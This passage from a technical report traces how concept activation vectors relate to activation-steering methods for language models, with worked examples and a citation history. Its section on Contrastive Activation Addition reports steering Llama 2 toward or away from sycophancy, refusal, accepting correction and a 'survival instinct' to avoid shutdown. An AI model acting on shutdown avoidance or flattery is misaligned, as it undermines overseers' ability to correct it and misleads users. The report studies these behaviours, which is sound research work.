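where p₊ is the prompt with the wanted property and p₋ is its opposite. If one prompt has fewer tokens, the method pads it to the same length and then subtracts token by token, so v is a short series of vectors. To steer, it multiplies them by a coefficient and adds them to the activations of the user's prompt at one layer, lined up with a chosen position near the start. The rest of the text feels the effect only through the model's own processing of those altered tokens.

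Adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector made GPT-2-XL complete "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Turner and colleagues also measured the effect of steering with a vector for weddings. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered texts contained a word such as "bride" or "married", compared with about 2% without steering. The wedding result is not typical, because for nearly all the other topics they tried, single-word vectors raised the share of texts on the topic by only 5 to 20 percentage points.

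Subtracting one activation from another uses the same arithmetic that Mikolov applied to word vectors. It also has the same weakness, because the difference between "Love" and "Hate" reflects everything that distinguishes the two words, including the phrases each tends to appear in. Bolukbasi and colleagues had combined ten gendered pairs to avoid this problem, and later steering methods also moved to larger sets of pairs.

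### The reading method of representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, treated reading and steering as two halves of one programme, which they call RepE. Their reading method takes its name, linear artificial tomography, from brain scanning, and like a brain scan it begins with a task that should make the relevant activity stand out:

1. *Design the task.* For a concept such as truthfulness, insert each example into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in it. For something the model does, such as being honest, ask a chat model to pretend to be an honest person and then a dishonest one, with the same statement after each instruction.
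2. *Record the activations.* For a concept, take the last token of the template, just before the model would give its verdict. For a behaviour, take every token of the response.
3. *Fit a linear model.* Group the activations into pairs, subtract one from the other, scale each difference to length one, and compute the first principal component of the differences. This is the reading vector v, and the score of a new text is f(x) · v.

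Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough to find a reading vector. Its accuracy depends heavily on the template. When Zou and colleagues gave a model pairs of situations without the template, the reading vector became much worse at identifying the happier situation in each pair.

The pairs don't have to be matched or labeled. If they are random, some differences run from false to true and others from true to false. Averaging them would cancel out most of the concept, but a principal component can still capture it because a difference and its reverse lie on the same axis.

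On TruthfulQA's hardest multiple-choice test, Zou and colleagues compared this method with two ways of using the model's output. Choosing the answer the model assigned the highest probability was correct 32% of the time, averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat. Asking the model to rate how true each answer was did better, at 47%. Reading vectors reached 57% to 61%, depending on which examples they came from. One of these set-ups still used 25 labelled examples to choose the layer and to determine which end of the axis meant "true".

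### Two pairs, three directions

A small example shows how the three main ways of computing a direction differ. Suppose a layer has two units, and a model reads two statements, each after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest:

| | Honest | Dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | (4, 4) | (1, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Statement 2 | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |

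Suppose a classifier is trained, as for a CAV, with a rule that puts the boundary in the middle of the widest gap between the two groups. The closest activations across the gap are those for statement 2, (3, 1) and (2, 1), which differ only in the first unit. The boundary is therefore the line where the first unit equals 2.5, and the direction is (1, 0). The second unit has no weight in this direction, although it changed a great deal for statement 1.

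The difference of means subtracts the average dishonest activation, (1.5, 0.5), from the average honest one, (3.5, 2.5). This gives (2, 2), or (0.71, 0.71) after scaling to length one. Averaging the two entries in the last column of the table gives the same result. Statement 1 influences the result more because its difference is five times as long as the other.

This method finds the first principal component of the differences, which are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) after scaling to length one. Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the average of its inputs. Here that would remove what the two pairs have in common and leave (−0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, −0.4), which lie on an axis at right angles to the average difference. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing every second difference when the pairs are matched. The inputs become (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0), whose average is (−0.2,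 0.4). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, 0.4) and (−0.8, −0.4), which both lie on the axis (0.89, 0.45). This axis is the reading vector. It could equally be written (−0.89, −0.45), so the method uses labels to determine which end means "honest".

All three directions give both honest activations higher scores than both dishonest ones, so they have the same reading accuracy on these four points. They would steer the model differently, because adding (1, 0) changes only one unit, while adding either of the others changes both.

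### Three ways to apply a vector

Once they had a reading vector, Zou and colleagues applied it to the activations in one of three ways. The table gives each formula for a vector of length one, with the effect on an activation that scores 2 along v and on one that scores −2:

| Operation | New activation | Score of 2 becomes | Score of −2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | f(x) + v | 3 | −1 |
| Conditional add | f(x) + sign(f(x) · v) v | 3 | −3 |
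| Project out | f(x) − (f(x) · v) v | 0 | 0 |

In practice, a coefficient scales v. Adding v moves every activation in the same direction, and subtracting it moves them all in the opposite direction. The conditional version strengthens whichever tendency an activation already has, making honest activations more honest and dishonest ones more dishonest. Projecting out v is the same operation Bolukbasi and colleagues used to erase gender from word vectors.

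A reading vector shifts the model's activations in the same direction for every input, which Zou and colleagues saw as a limitation. As an alternative, they ran each input under two opposite instructions, for example to be truthful and to be untruthful, and added the difference between the resulting activations. On the same TruthfulQA test, the reading vector raised the 13-billion-weight model's score from 35.9% to 42.4%, and this "contrast vector" raised it to 54.0%. The contrast vector required more than three times the computation, because the model has to process each input under the extra instructions.

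### Averaging hundreds of pairs

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, went back to a single fixed vector and concentrated on getting cleaner pairs. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour in question. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change in the way it speaks, and agreeing counts as accepting correction from people. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (c₊) and once by the other letter (c₋). For a set of n questions q,

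v = (1/n) × sum over all questions of [f(q, c₊) − f(q, c₋)]

where f is the activation at the answer letter. The two texts in a pair differ by one token. That token is itself a possible confound, and Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter. Averaging cancels the letter only if the answer with the behaviour is "A" about as often as it is "B". They therefore also checked that the activations separated by behaviour, which began to happen about a third of the way through the network.

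To steer the model, CAA adds a multiple of v to the activations at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt. CAA doesn't rescale v, so a multiplier of 1 shifts each activation by the average difference between the activations for the two answers.

The tests covered seven behaviours, including refusing requests, flattering the user and wanting to avoid being shut down, on versions of Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion weights. In the smaller model, steering worked best around layer 13. Some of the results for the larger model, on 50 held-out questions per behaviour, were as follows. The numbers are the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour:

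| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Flattery (sycophancy) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

For six of the seven behaviours, adding the vector raised the probability and subtracting the vector lowered it. For flattery, adding the vector slightly lowered the probability.

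Panickssery and colleagues made their vectors from "A" and "B" answers, so the vectors might only have changed how the model picks letters. To check, they asked the questions without answer options and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. The ratings generally moved with the multiplier, including those for flattery. When a user suggested eating only dessert, the model praised the idea with the flattery vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. Larger multipliers made the text worse, which limited how strongly they could steer the model.

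### The methods beside the CAV

| Method | Data | Direction | Where it is read or added | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV (2017) | Pictures of a concept, random pictures | Normal to a classifier's boundary | One layer; derivative of a class score along v | Stripes matter for "zebra" |
| Sentence vectors (2022) | 100 sentences per sentiment | Difference of means of optimised vectors | Added at a middle layer, first token | Sentences recovered at over 99 BLEU |
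| CCS (2022) | Unlabelled yes-or-no questions | Weights of a probe trained for consistency | Read at the last token | 71.2% correct, against 67.2% |
| ITI (2023) | Labelled true and false answers | Difference of means in each head | Added in 48 heads at every new token | 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA |
| ActAdd (2023) | One pair of prompts | Difference of two activations | Added at one layer, near the start of the prompt | Wedding words in over 90% of texts, against 2% |
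| RepE (2023) | 5 to 128 pairs | First principal component of differences | Read at the last token or throughout the response; added at several layers | About 60% on TruthfulQA by reading, against 32% |
| CAA (2023) | Hundreds of pairs | Mean of pair differences | Read at the answer letter; added at every token after the prompt | Six of seven behaviours steered both ways in the larger model |

The arithmetic in the third column was mostly old. The biggest change from TCAV was in the examples. A CAV can pick up the background of its concept pictures, whereas a contrast pair keeps the background the same. White had made such pairs by blurring photographs, but few visual concepts can be added to a picture without changing something else. This is easy with text, because a researcher can change one instruction or one letter and leave the rest unchanged. Using pairs improves the direction by balancing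 the two groups, though matching up the same examples does not change their difference of means, as the toy example showed.

A picture has one activation per layer, but a text has one for each token, so researchers working with language models also had to choose a token position. That choice can matter as much as the formula for the vector. Zou and colleagues tested their truthfulness reading on prompts in which the user mentions a random guess at the answer. For the 7-billion-weight model, the guess lowered the reading's accuracy from 53.9% to 37.9% at the last token, but by at most 2.8 points at the tokens of the word "truthfulness" in the template. A vector that seems to track flattery at one position may therefore track the truth more closely a few tokens earlier.

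The steering papers also measured a different outcome. With no class score to differentiate, they shifted the activations a finite distance along a direction and evaluated the resulting text by counting words, asking people or having another language model grade it. This can show whether a direction changes what a model does in practice, but the shift can also cause side effects that do not arise in TCAV, such as repetitive or incoherent writing.

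Finally, the concept vector for "striped" describes an input, while the later directions for refusal, flattery and honesty describe what the model does in response. Zou and colleagues used separate templates for concepts and behaviours. They found that the behaviour templates were better for tracking whether a model was inclined to act immorally or seek power, as opposed to judging whether a described action was immoral.

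### The recipe in 2026

The contrastive methods have since merged into a fairly standard procedure. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, describe a version that follows an earlier pipeline called Persona Vectors:

1. A person writes a short definition of a behaviour.
2. A language model, GPT-5 in their case, turns the definition into 5 pairs of opposite prompts, 100 questions, and a separate set of questions for testing.
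3. The model under study answers every question under both prompts of every pair. This gives 5 × 100 = 500 pairs of answers.
4. At each layer, average the activations over the tokens of each answer and subtract the "negative" average from the "positive" one. The mean of the 500 differences is the steering vector for that layer.
5. Try different layers and coefficients, with a language model as the judge of the steered text, and keep the best combination.

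The vector is still a difference of means, but it now comes from the model's own answers, in which the model shows the behaviour, whereas CAA used answer letters that the researchers supplied. *PERSONA* (2026), which extracts vectors for personality traits, automates the same stages and also has a model write the scoring rules. In its tests, the vectors worked about as well when smaller, openly available models wrote the prompts. A user of TCAV had to collect pictures of stripes, but here the user writes a sentence, so what the concept means in practice depends on how the prompt-writing model interprets it.

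Step 5 takes the most work because every combination of layer and coefficient requires new text and new grading. Robertson and colleagues allowed 50 trials per concept, over all layers and nine coefficients from 0.5 to 4.5. To save trials, they first measured how well the 500 differences agree at each layer by averaging the cosine similarity between pairs of differences, using activations at the last token of the prompt. In the toy example, the differences (3, 4) and (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.6. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement took 39.8% fewer trials on average to get within 5% of the best result.

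Some concepts remained hard to steer even with a better search. For these, the differences often agreed across the 5 prompt pairs for one question but pointed in other directions for other questions. The more a concept's differences varied between questions, the lower its best steering score tended to be (correlation −0.46). Averaging 500 differences removes random variation, but when the right direction depends on the question, the average may not suit any question well.

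## What the later papers cite, and who built on TCAV directly

The steering methods of 2022 and 2023 find a direction from examples that have a property and examples that lack it, much as Kim and colleagues did for stripes. From this resemblance, people can claim that Kim and colleagues did it first, that their work influenced the later methods, or that the later authors credit them. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

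### Evidence for priority, influence and credit

When Kim and colleagues' TCAV paper appeared in November 2017, Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found a gender direction by subtracting word vectors and had trained a linear classifier on such vectors, and Upchurch and colleagues had already added a difference of means to the activations of an image classifier. Kim and colleagues' stronger claims to priority are for measuring how fast a class score changes along a concept direction and for building a significance test into the method.

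The best evidence of influence is a statement in a later paper that an idea came from TCAV. Without one, we can look for parts that Kim and colleagues added, such as the derivative of the class score, the relative CAV or the repeated retraining against random examples. None of the six language-model methods from 2022 and 2023 described above (sentence vectors, CCS, ITI, ActAdd, RepE and CAA) uses any of these. Using the difference of means doesn't show influence, because it is older than TCAV.

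Whether one paper credits another is the easiest thing to check, since it only takes reading the text and reference list. But credit is a poor guide to influence, because authors often cite related work they found after they had their own idea. For example, Li and colleagues cite a 2023 post by Turner and others about adding a vector to GPT-2-XL, but Turner and colleagues write that Li and colleagues developed ITI independently.

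A missing citation doesn't prove ignorance either. Authors may leave out a paper because they think it belongs to another topic, or because a more recent paper makes the same point. The clearest case is ITI, which doesn't cite the TCAV paper even though Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both.

### The citation record

Zou and colleagues cite the TCAV paper in a section on earlier work, where they list it with three others that located concepts in "directions in feature space". They also cite Alain and Bengio's probes and Upchurch's face editing in that section, and the paper mentions Mikolov's word vectors and the gender bias that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in them. They add that earlier work on concept representations focused mainly on vision models. Their account of earlier work is the fullest of the 2023 papers.

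In their introduction, Zou and colleagues contrast two views from neuroscience, one that thinking results from connections between individual neurons and another that it results from patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. They adopt the population view and write that it "currently has no analogue in machine learning". This is hard to reconcile with their own reference list, since a CAV is a pattern across all the activations in a layer, and TCAV measures how that pattern affects a network's decision. They may have meant that nobody had built a whole research programme on the population view, which is a more defensible claim.

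Li and colleagues trace the idea of changing activations to Plug and Play Language Models and two later methods for controlling text. They cite Alain and Bengio for probes, and follow CCS in reading truth from activations. One direction they tried for ITI, the "probe weight direction", is the vector perpendicular to a probe's boundary, which is a CAV for truthfulness in this report's terminology. They also noted that it was unclear whether the directions CCS finds affect a model's processing of truth or merely correlate with it. Kim and colleagues had designed TCAV to answer the same kind of question about image classifiers.

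Turner and colleagues give a longer history, which includes Larsen's and White's work on smiling faces, Mikolov's word vectors, Plug and Play Language Models, and the sentence vectors of Subramani, Suresh and Peters. They also cite an experiment by several of them on controlling a network that solves mazes. The TCAV paper isn't in their reference list, even in a version that reports tests on LLaMA-3, which Meta released in 2024. That version discusses RepE, which cites TCAV, so they could have found the paper there, though they may have missed it in RepE's very long reference list.

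They also sort earlier methods in a table by how each one gets its vector and whether it applies the vector to a model's weights or activations. TCAV, as published, applies its vector to neither, because it only computes a derivative. People who define the field as changing a model while it runs will therefore tend to leave TCAV out, which may explain the omission better than ignorance of TCAV does.

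In their related-work section, Panickssery and colleagues compare CAA with ActAdd, ITI, RepE and the "in-context vectors" of Liu and colleagues, which steer a model by shifting the outputs of its attention heads. All four methods date from 2023. CAA's descent from ActAdd is well documented. Alexander Turner co-wrote both papers, and Panickssery and colleagues describe CAA as similar to ActAdd. Burns and colleagues derive CCS from the logic of negation, and they name no earlier technique for finding concept directions when they describe the method.

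| Method | Sources the authors name | Treatment of the TCAV paper |
|---|---|---|
| CCS (2022) | The logic of negation | Not mentioned in the account of the method |
| ITI (2023) | Plug and Play Language Models, CCS, probes | Not in the reference list |
| ActAdd (2023; version with LLaMA-3 tests) | Face editing, word vectors, Plug and Play Language Models | Not in the reference list |
| RepE (2023) | Neuroscience, word vectors, probes, image generators, ActAdd | Cited among four works on directions |
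| CAA (2023) | ActAdd, ITI, RepE, in-context vectors | Not mentioned in the related-work section |

Reference lists can change between versions of a paper, so an absence from one version is not proof that every version lacks the citation.

Later papers mostly repeat the same history. Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) begins with word embeddings, which he credits with first revealing that meaning could correspond to directions. He then explains the linear representation hypothesis, the broader idea that networks represent concepts as directions, and presents steering as inspired by it. The background chapter has no section on CAVs, although one of the directions he examines comes from a linear classifier trained on activations. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) credits this hypothesis to Mikolov and two more recent groups, and the use of linear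 classifiers to find steering vectors to Alain and Bengio and to Li and colleagues. Crediting Alain and Bengio is fair, because Kim and colleagues did so too. But Alain and Bengio used their probes only to read information from activations, so the credit omits Kim and colleagues' step of using a classifier's normal to test how a concept affects the output.

### A steering vector for one sentence

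The term "steering vector" comes from research that had little to do with explaining networks. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, writes that he and his co-authors coined it in their 2022 paper on GPT-2, which Turner and colleagues cite for the term. It originally meant a vector that, when added, made the model produce one particular sentence exactly. Subramani notes that people now commonly use the term for a vector that pushes a model towards a concept.

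The 2022 work grew out of a 2019 study by Subramani and others on LSTMs, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary, called its hidden state, from each token to the next. They wanted to know whether a frozen language model could serve as a general-purpose text generator, with a smaller program trained for each task to find the vector that the model would turn into text. They found the vector for each sentence much as in the later GPT-2 experiments, except that they added it to the hidden state at every step.

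The largest of their three models reproduced sentences almost perfectly, matching at least 99% of the tokens. A vector with enough capacity could store a sentence without using anything the model had learned about language, so they also tested sequences of random tokens. Real sentences were much easier to recover than random sequences of the same length, but the vectors could still store random sequences of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly. For short sentences, good recovery is therefore weak evidence that the vector reflects how the model represents language.

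This is a well-documented origin for steering that doesn't derive from TCAV. The aim was to control text without retraining a model, and concepts became part of the work only with the 2022 experiment on positive and negative reviews. Subramani calls that experiment the first demonstration of concept steering at inference time (while a trained model is running). That claim is too broad, because Dathathri and colleagues had already steered GPT-2 towards topics and sentiments in 2019 without changing its weights, and the draft TCAV paper had reported adding concept vectors to an image classifier in 2017. The record seems to support the narrower claim that Subramani, Suresh and Peters were early in steering a transformer language model with a fixed difference of means.

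### People who worked on both

Ideas can also spread through people, without citations. Wattenberg is the best example. Besides TCAV and ITI, he co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper that considers how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. Turner and colleagues say they follow this paper in hypothesizing that networks represent features as directions, and *In-Distribution Steering* cites it for the same idea. So a later author who never read the TCAV paper may still have learned to think in terms of directions partly from one of its authors. That would be Wattenberg's influence, and it is much weaker evidence for the influence of TCAV itself.

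James Zou (not the Andy Zou who led the RepE paper) is another possible link between CAVs and language model steering. He co-wrote the 2016 paper on the gender direction in word vectors, the 2021 paper on correcting an image classifier's mistakes by adding CAVs, and Liu and colleagues' 2023 paper on steering language models with in-context vectors. Nothing in the record shows that the 2023 method came from the 2021 one, but he could have carried the idea across.

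Li and colleagues and Turner and colleagues also both cite two papers on editing a model's weights, in each case for the side effects of such editing. One, from 2023, was co-written by Been Kim, the lead author of TCAV. The other is by Brown, Kvinge and others, who had shown in 2021 how to tamper with TCAV's results. The steering researchers were evidently reading recent work by people who knew TCAV well, which makes it less likely that they had never heard of TCAV and more likely that they did not consider it relevant.

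The ITI paper, which Viégas and Wattenberg co-wrote, is the closest thing to a statement from the TCAV team on where steering came from. It traces the changing of activations to Plug and Play Language Models and does not claim TCAV as a source, although an early draft of the TCAV paper had proposed adjusting a network's results with CAVs. Viégas and Wattenberg had good reason to claim the connection if they saw one, but the proposal was brief and they dropped it from the conference version, so they may not have thought of it as a source.

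### Language-model methods that use CAVs by name

Several methods openly build on TCAV. The three described earlier for image classifiers (RCAV, the counterfactual method and ClArC) all start from Kim and colleagues' vectors. For language models, the most direct example is *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They say TCAV inspired their method, Generation with Concept Activation Vectors (GCAV), and they compute the CAV, v, in the same way, by dividing a linear classifier's weights w by their length. Instead of pictures, they use about 100 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt leads a model to produce text with a concept, such as toxicity, and the other leads it to produce text without it.

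The GCAV-Output variant first filters the prompts, keeping positive prompts only if their responses showed the concept and negative prompts only if theirs didn't. GCAV-Input uses the prompts unfiltered.

Kim and colleagues used only the direction of the boundary and discarded the rest of the classifier. Zhang and colleagues use all of it, because the classifier also estimates the probability that an activation will lead to toxic text. To remove toxicity, they look for the smallest push along v that brings this probability down to a chosen limit, p₀. When the probability is already below the limit, they leave the activation alone. Otherwise the size of the push is

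ε = (s₀ − b − w · e) ÷ ‖w‖

where e is the activation, b is the classifier's constant term, ‖w‖ is the length of w, and s₀ is the classifier score that corresponds to the probability p₀. The new activation is e + εv.

Suppose the classifier calls an activation toxic when 3a + 4b is more than 20, the same rule as in the striped example. Then w = (3, 4), the constant term is −20 and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). If the limit is a probability of 0.5, s₀ is 0. The table shows the push for three activations.

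| Activation | Classifier score | Push along the CAV | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 8 | −1.6 | (3.04, 2.72) |
| (3, 3) | 1 | −0.2 | (2.88, 2.84) |
| (1, 2) | −9 | none | (1, 2) |

Both altered activations land exactly on the boundary. ActAdd and CAA would have pushed all three by the same amount, including the one that needed no change. A calculated push should therefore do less damage to harmless text, but it depends on the classifier being right. The push is only large enough to stop the classifier from predicting toxicity, so if the CAV mostly represents swearing, a polite but hateful reply would get no push.

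The method can also handle several concepts at once, for example adding one style while removing another. The program then minimizes the total size of the pushes while satisfying every concept's probability limit. It has to solve for the pushes together because the CAVs for related concepts overlap, so a push along one changes the classifier score for the other.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with ActAdd, among others, using the 1,000 most toxic prompts from a standard collection. An automatic service scored the toxicity of the replies. They tested Llama-2-7b-chat, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, and the plain Llama-2-7b:

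| Method | Toxicity, chat model | Toxicity, plain model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.181 | 0.415 |
| Prompt asking for non-toxic text | 0.191 | 0.445 |
| ActAdd | 0.162 | 0.403 |
| GCAV-Input | 0.123 | 0.349 |
| GCAV-Output | 0.088 | 0.396 |

GCAV-Output cut the chat model's toxicity by about half, but it was barely better than ActAdd on the plain model. A method that combines the word probabilities of several models had the lowest toxicity on the plain model, 0.214, but Zhang and colleagues excluded it from the comparison because its text had a very high perplexity, meaning that another language model assigned the text a very low probability. They attribute its low toxicity to replies that were often short and unrelated to the prompt, such as "What?" or "Me too".

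On sentiment, GCAV-Output succeeded 55.7% of the time with the chat model, compared with 52.8% for a simple prompt and 42.4% for ActAdd. With the plain model, the three methods were within about three percentage points of each other.

These results show that CAVs can work as steering vectors, but not that they are better than the vectors other methods use. GCAV differs from ActAdd in two ways, and either could explain the improvement. GCAV learns its direction from about 100 pairs of prompts instead of one, and it calculates a separate strength for each input. Testing GCAV's calculated strength with a different direction, or the CAV with a fixed strength, would have separated the two effects.

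GCAV also leaves out much of what Kim and colleagues contributed, including the class-score derivative and the TCAV score. The paper names TCAV as its inspiration and uses the classifier's normal, which is the part of TCAV closest to an ordinary probe.

### How widely CAVs spread to language models

Two papers from early 2025 disagree about how widely CAVs have been applied to large language models (LLMs). Zhang and colleagues write that CAVs "have since been widely adopted in tasks involving LLMs". In their survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues call CAVs "directly tied to representation engineering" but say that researchers have not applied them extensively to language models.

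The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives three examples of CAV adoption. One, a 2024 paper, used CAVs to interpret the safety mechanisms of language models. Zhang and colleagues describe the other two, Liu's in-context vectors and a 2024 paper on "function vectors", only as similar to CAVs. Counting every similar vector as a CAV would make adoption look wide, but it would also make the whole steering literature descend from TCAV by definition.

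### Overlooked work or separate origins

Researchers on language models may have overlooked a relevant method. The sentence in the RepE introduction supports this reading, and so does the fact that Li and colleagues tested a direction built exactly like a CAV without using the name. Turner and colleagues also argue that adding a vector gives stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that a model *uses* a feature. Kim and colleagues had gone beyond probes for much the same reason, and their draft used much the same method.

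Researchers who overlook TCAV may have to rediscover its problems. The survey by Bartoszcze and colleagues is a small example. Its paragraph on CAVs notes that they change from layer to layer and that a single CAV can mix several concepts, two problems that Nicolson and colleagues had studied in image classifiers. Many pages later, the survey lists similar open problems for steering without mentioning CAVs: it is hard to predict which layers will respond best, and adding a vector may change other concepts as well. The tests already tried on CAVs, such as comparing the vectors of related concepts, would have been an obvious place to start.

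The other reading is that the later methods had their own sources and a different purpose. Turner and colleagues name face editing and word vectors as sources, Li and colleagues name Plug and Play Language Models, and Subramani's work began with LSTMs. These are plausible origins, and they explain the methods without TCAV. TCAV and steering also share earlier sources, since Kim and colleagues cite Mikolov as well as Alain and Bengio. That could make the two look alike even if neither influenced the other.

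The purposes also differed. Kim and colleagues wanted to tell people how much a concept counts towards a classifier's decision, and deliberately did so without changing the network, while the steering researchers wanted to change what a model writes. A user who only wants fewer toxic replies can judge a steering method by the replies, and has less need to know how sensitive a class score is to the direction.

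The second reading is more convincing about origins, because the later papers name their sources, those sources fit the methods, and the methods lack the parts that only TCAV had. The purpose argument is weaker as a defence of the omissions. Li, Turner, Zou and their colleagues all say that their directions reveal something about what a model represents or uses, as well as changing its output. That claim makes a 2017 method for testing whether a network uses a concept relevant, whether or not it gave them the idea.

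## Classifier weights or difference of means: one result in two literatures

One way to check whether overlooking earlier work did harm is to compare how researchers on CAVs and on language models answered the same technical question. Almost every method described so far needs a single vector to represent a concept, and both groups had to choose one. Kim and colleagues used the normal to a classifier's boundary, and most of the steering papers used the difference of means. These two vectors can point in quite different directions. Neuroscientists had explained why by 2013. Researchers on CAVs applied that explanation in 2022, and researchers on language models found the same result by experiment in 2023.

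### What a classifier's weights contain

Researchers who record brain activity through many channels, such as electrodes on the scalp, often train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart, then assume that the channels with the largest weights pick up the relevant activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that this can be wrong, because a classifier also gives weight to channels that hold only noise if they help cancel the noise in other channels. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

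Their simplest example has two channels, and it works equally well for a layer with two units. The first unit holds the concept plus some noise, s + d, and the second holds the noise alone, d. In a brain recording the noise might be a heartbeat. In a language model it could be anything unrelated to the concept, such as the topic of the text. Suppose s is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and d is either 3 or −3:

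| Input | Concept | Activation (s + d, d) | First unit | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | present | (4, 3) | 4 | 1 |
| B | absent | (2, 3) | 2 | −1 |
| C | present | (−2, −3) | −2 | 1 |
| D | absent | (−4, −3) | −4 | −1 |

The best classifier subtracts the second unit from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), and it gets all four inputs right. The average of the inputs with the concept is (1, 0) and the average of the others is (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). Classifying the inputs along this direction with a cutoff of 0 gets B and C wrong, which is no better than guessing. The angle between the classifier weights and the difference of means is 45 degrees.

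The ranking reverses for steering. Adding (1, −1) to input B gives (3, 2), which scores 1, so the classifier detects the concept. But this changes the second unit, which carries no information about the concept, to a value it doesn't have in any of the four inputs. Adding the difference of means to B gives (4, 3), which is input A, with the same noise as B and the concept present.

Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a *filter*, which extracts the signal, and call the vector that shows where the signal appears a *pattern*. They prove that one can recover the pattern from the filter:

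A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

Each column of W holds the weights for one output, and the matching column of A is its pattern. Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which shows how much each pair of units varies together, and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. With a single output, Σ_ŝ is the variance of the classifier's score. In the example, the rows of Σₓ are (10, 9) and (9, 9). Multiplying by the weights (1, −1) gives (10 − 9, 9 − 9) = (1, 0). Dividing by the score's variance, which is 1, gives the pattern (1, 0).

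For a classifier fitted by least squares, the pattern is the covariance of each channel with the label. When the label has two values, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the two class means. Correcting the classifier's weights therefore gives the same direction as this difference, which can be computed without a classifier.

In a 64-channel simulation with 100 datasets, the weights of three classifiers correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 to 0.76, while the recovered patterns correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99. Penalizing large weights, the common remedy, narrowed this gap but did not close it. The covariance between the data and the label matched the true pattern as well as the recovered patterns did. Haufe and colleagues note that their result holds for any use of linear classifiers. Their conversion is now routine in neuroimaging. For example, *Spatiotemporal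 Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it through a standard software package.

### The warning and the CAV

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) applied this argument to neural networks, citing Haufe and colleagues and using the same two-unit example. If the noise changes direction, the weights must turn to stay at right angles to it, whereas a change in the signal's direction only requires rescaling them. The noise therefore largely determines which way the weights point. The exception is unstructured noise, which is equally strong in every direction, so no choice of weights can cancel it. In that case the smallest weight vector that recovers the signal points along it, and the normal and the difference of means agree. For the neurons of VGG-16, an image classifier, Kindermans and colleagues found that a learned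 signal direction captured more information than the weights did, so structured noise seems to be the usual case.

One of the co-authors was Been Kim, whose TCAV paper appeared six months later and still used the classifier's normal.

This choice affects the TCAV score because the gradient that TCAV multiplies by the CAV is a kind of filter. Suppose the rest of the network in the example has the gradient (1, 2). Adding the concept to an input raises only the first unit, so it raises the class score. The difference of means gives a sensitivity of 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, which has the right sign. The classifier's normal, scaled to length one, gives 0.71 − 1.41 = −0.71. If every input had this gradient, the TCAV score would be 1 with the difference of means and 0 with the classifier's normal.

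Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested for this problem in CAVs and proposed the "pattern-CAV", which for a yes-or-no concept is the difference of means. They inserted concepts into images, for example by printing timestamps on photographs of skin lesions or brightening X-rays of hands. They then ran each image through the network with and without the concept and treated the change in activation as the true direction. The pattern-CAV had a higher cosine similarity with this direction than the normal of a support vector machine (SVM), the kind of classifier most often used for CAVs, at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets. The SVM was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

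The alignment test somewhat favours the pattern-CAV, because the "true" direction is also a difference between activations. Two other tests depend less on how the pattern-CAV is computed. In a set of synthetic birds, each class had one defining part, such as a wing or a beak, and all the other parts were random. An accurate network had to use the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. The pattern-CAV gave scores of 0 or 1 in all three networks tested, while the classifiers' normals did so in only one. In VGG-16, noise in the normal gave "wing" the wrong sign.

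The other test retrained networks to ignore an unwanted clue by penalizing the gradient along the CAV. The advantage of the pattern-CAV depended on the network and the clue. In VGG-16, the timestamp supplied 62% of the network's evidence before correction, 55% after correction with the SVM's normal, and 26% after correction with the pattern-CAV. In the other two networks, the choice of vector changed this share by 3 percentage points or less. On test images that all had timestamps, however, one of those two networks reached 73% accuracy with the pattern-CAV and 59% with the SVM's normal. When the clue was the brightness of hand X-rays, the same network did worse with the pattern-CAV, with 67% accuracy against 73%.

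### The same comparison in language models

Li and colleagues faced the choice when they built ITI, which pushes selected attention heads towards true answers. They described two "natural choices", the normal to the probe's boundary and the vector between the two means, and tested both on LLaMA-7B, along with a random direction and the direction from CCS, the method that needs no labels. They tuned the strength α separately for each direction:

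| Direction of the push | True × informative | Multiple-choice accuracy | Change in the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
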